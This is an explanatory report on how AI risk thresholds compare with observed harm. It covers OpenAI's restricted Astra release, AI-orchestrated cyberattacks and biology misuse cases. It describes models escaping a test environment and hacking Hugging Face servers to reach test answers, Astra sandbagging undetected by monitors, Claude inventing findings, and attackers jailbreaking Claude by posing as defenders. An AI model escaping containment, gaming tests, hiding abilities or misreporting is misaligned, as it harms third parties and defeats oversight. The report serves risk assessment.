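Early internal benchmark results also helped raise concern while the experts were still gathering evidence. The later scores covered hundreds of flaws, which makes it less likely that Astra's success with two products was luck. The published account of the expert-led tests doesn't compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the benchmark scores allowed that comparison.

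OpenAI could reach a firm conclusion partly because evaluators can safely attack real software in a laboratory, whereas they cannot do the equivalent with a biological weapon. A model also could not fake an exploit that experts had checked, though it might deliberately fail a test to hide an ability. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without monitors reliably detecting it.

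### The restricted release

OpenAI had to protect against people using Astra for attacks, so it trained the model to refuse more requests, added classifiers that block dangerous answers, and imposed tighter limits on suspicious accounts. It also had to protect against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had authorised, so it added a system that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI acknowledged that harm could occur before this system intervened.

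Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts meant to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, eight attempts would give about an even chance of success. The attacker would still have to get past the classifiers and would risk losing the account. Four outside companies looked for ways around the protections and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI also searched, with the advantage of seeing Astra's reasoning and the internal safety rules. It found new ways around the protections and added defences against them.

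OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical safeguards, so outsiders had nothing to judge these against. Its framework required the company to specify such a standard but did not contain one. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first. OpenAI published a summary of the safeguards with the release, and its own leaders decided that they were sufficient.

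OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations first. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it over the next few days. The standard version could help people review code and repair flaws, but refused more advanced work such as building an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous. A small group of testers got access to the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend some of those functions to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

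The restrictions greatly change what people can do with the same model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits in its standard form and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The company therefore has to keep attackers out of the programme without excluding too many of the people who fix software. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI accepted that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

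## Comparing thresholds with what happened in the world

A capability threshold is partly a forecast. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it implied that people with unrestricted access to the model could do severe harm. One way to test such forecasts is to see whether harm rose as models reached the thresholds. The public record includes real attacks, attempts at misuse and several break-ins by models during tests.

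### Why harm data are a weak check

Developers usually add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, so nobody observes what the same model would have done without them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The safeguards may explain this, but Anthropic may also have missed some misuse of these models.

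Developers also see only how people use their own models. Anthropic describes a platform for researchers that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic can't easily tell a request that moved to another model from one that somebody abandoned. People who download a model's weights can run it where no developer can monitor its use.

Total damage is no better as a measure, because estimates of the cost of cybercrime are too uncertain to reveal even a large rise.

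### Attacks that people ran with AI

The first well-documented case came before any OpenAI model had a High rating for cybersecurity. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests.

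Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen passwords, moved between systems and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main transitions, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the group had to check its results.

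Earlier evaluators had predicted the kind of help a model would give attackers, but not how much of the work it would do. Rodriguez and colleagues had concluded in early 2025 that AI mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, which fits a campaign that relied mostly on existing open-source tools. However, a test of whether models could complete attacks without human help would have understated the risk. Claude Opus 4.5, released after the campaign, never finished The Last Ones, and the earlier models available to the group would presumably have done no better. The group didn't need a model that could finish alone, because a person approved each stage. Nor did it need to succeed against most of its targets. It succeeded against a "handful" of them, or about one in six if that means five.

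By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations used AI agents to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security products detected it. Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also took login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

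Anthropic writes that lone operators now sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This agrees with the test by Sperisen and colleagues and suggests that giving the tasks directly to a current model was a better guide than the RAND trial of people using chatbots.

The cases fit OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns scaling up attacks, better than its Critical one. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarised them as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Anthropic considers faster work across the whole attack chain a more pronounced risk than the mass development of exploits, which many cyber benchmarks measure. Those benchmarks are still relevant, because developers have restricted the models that score highest on them.

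Anthropic found similar evidence in a broader sample of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the accounts, about 560, used AI to write malware and similar tools. This work roughly corresponds to the phase that Google's experts had estimated to be the most expensive part of an attack.

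These figures suggest that harm moved in the direction evaluators expected, but they can't show by how much. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to study, and it chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and new. A rise in complex misuse could also partly reflect better detection. An independent count of successful attacks, made the same way every year, would be much stronger evidence.

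A feared rise in attacks may also not happen. Suppose researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in software that runs much of the web, and many people expect attackers to exploit it before website owners can install a fix. A few days later, nobody has reported mass attacks.

That lack of reports would not show that the fear was mistaken. Intrusions can take months to discover, and the warning may have prevented harm by prompting websites to restrict access until they had installed the fix.

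### Models that attacked without being asked

Other incidents in 2026 involved no criminal or spy. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test on 11 July and reached the database that held the test's answers. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and that they had become "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

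The models carried out the whole intrusion, from escaping their test environment to running their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how they had earlier turned a tool for storing software into a message board, and later used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

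Before the incident, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber capability, so the model's ability should not have been a complete surprise. But the rating did not estimate how likely the model was to attack someone without being told to. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of that behaviour, using very hard tasks where attacking the surrounding systems offered a tempting shortcut. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a test modelled on one incident mainly measures whether something similar would happen again.

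Axios also reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Tests on cyber ranges had already shown that leading models could attack simulated networks, but those tests don't measure whether a model would avoid attacking real ones.

Pazzanese (2026) writes in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year.

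Most published thresholds fit these events poorly. They describe what a model can do or how much it helps people, and the usual safeguards, such as refusals and account bans, target users. A model acting outside its instructions can do harm before release, when it has no outside users. Its ability may matter less than its behaviour and how well it is contained. OpenAI now treats misuse and unauthorised actions as separate pathways to harm, and considers unauthorised actions in internal work as well as in released products.

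Attacks by people and incidents caused by AI agents also leave different evidence. Investigators of human attackers study motives, contacts and habits, but *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no network of associates, that its intent may be hidden in its training, and that it might do in hours what people do over weeks. But a developer whose own model causes an incident can have detailed records of what the model did. These records make incidents during testing unusually informative, if the developer reads them in time and publishes what it finds.

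Incidents of either kind are difficult to count because the labels vary. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor that uses AI-generated summaries, classes the breach as disruption of critical infrastructure, although it also records that no customer data was stolen. A count based on such labels would put this breach in the same category as a blackout.

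### Attempts at misuse in biology

Anthropic's September report also describes five uses of Claude that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before.

| Research | What Claude did | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more dangerous | Edited later research papers and reports | Blocked the original grant application |
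| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of smallpox evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Venom toxins for use in medicines | Helped build a catalogue and a design program | Mostly did not block it |
| Redesigned toxins and related proteins | Helped with the design work and progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

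The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. All five projects had possible medical or protective uses. Anthropic judged Claude's help in the bird flu case to be mainly clerical. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the cases are not evidence that biological threats boosted by Claude are imminent.

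The users' expertise is the most useful detail for checking thresholds, because OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons are about novices. These users were trained researchers, and some apparently had access to laboratories and live viruses. Anthropic deliberately allowed the toxin work because its filter is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. The cases therefore strengthen the argument for also studying what models add to experts' work, but they don't show whether a novice could now succeed.

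The lack of an attack is even less informative. Terrorists have tried only crude chemical, biological and similar weapons of low lethality since 2001, according to *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. If severe biological attacks would happen once every 50 years on average without AI, and AI doubled that rate, the chance of seeing none in three years would fall only from 94% to 89%. Even if AI made such attacks ten times as frequent, three years without one would still be more likely than not.

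Public evidence of terrorists using AI mostly concerns conventional violence, which the thresholds for biology and cyber do not cover. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former Boko Haram members told her they had begun using AI years earlier. She also describes tests by the US Government Accountability Office, published in November 2026, in which four leading chatbots produced viable plans for bombings and other attacks. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, discusses a teenager arrested in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it.

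Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that developers should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. If that is right, harm could grow without any single model crossing a threshold.

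### Naming the warning signs in advance

Severe harms are too rare to count, so several researchers and officials want to agree in advance on earlier signs to look for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete triggers tied to observable indicators. Agreeing on such triggers beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad sign later or to treat every alarming story as proof.

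Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, gives an example from 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. His team had already agreed that the sign of a possible pandemic would be sustained spread between people. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise, and did not alert the president. He proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action:

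| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated genetic sequence, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of DNA synthesis machines |

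These triggers are closer to harm than test scores are, because each is evidence that knowledge has turned into physical ability. But some of the actions have to be taken before anyone can tell that a trigger has been met. Without tracing tools, a DNA supplier might never learn that an AI model had designed a sequence, and without independent testing, evidence for the first trigger could stay inside a company. The word "substantially" is also open to the same disputes as the developers' own wording. AISI found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which may already come close to meeting the first trigger, depending on how novices without AI would have done.

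The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI may occur. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, told Pazzanese that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, as in some frontier AI laws. He expects the cause to be either a model with downloadable weights or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

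That prediction would fail only if the attackers used a well-safeguarded closed model. After an attack, many people would probably see it as proof that the safeguards were poor, so someone needs to apply a standard for "poorly safeguarded" beforehand. The prediction also concerns the form of an attack, not its timing or the capability required. If it came true, that would support stricter release rules but wouldn't show whether evaluators had set their cut-off scores correctly.

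Forecasts with dates and probabilities are easier to score, but the wait can be long. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026 how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Spread evenly over the period, 62% is about 4% a year, so even if that forecast is right, there is about an 82% chance of five years without such an event. Questions about nearer and smaller events, such as the first confirmed case of one of Panjabi's triggers, would give evaluators feedback sooner.

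All these lists cover only harms that people have thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios, then estimate the likelihood and damage of each one as an insurance underwriter would. A watch list limited to criminals, spies and terrorists would not have included the Hugging Face incident, in which a model broke into another company to cheat on a test.
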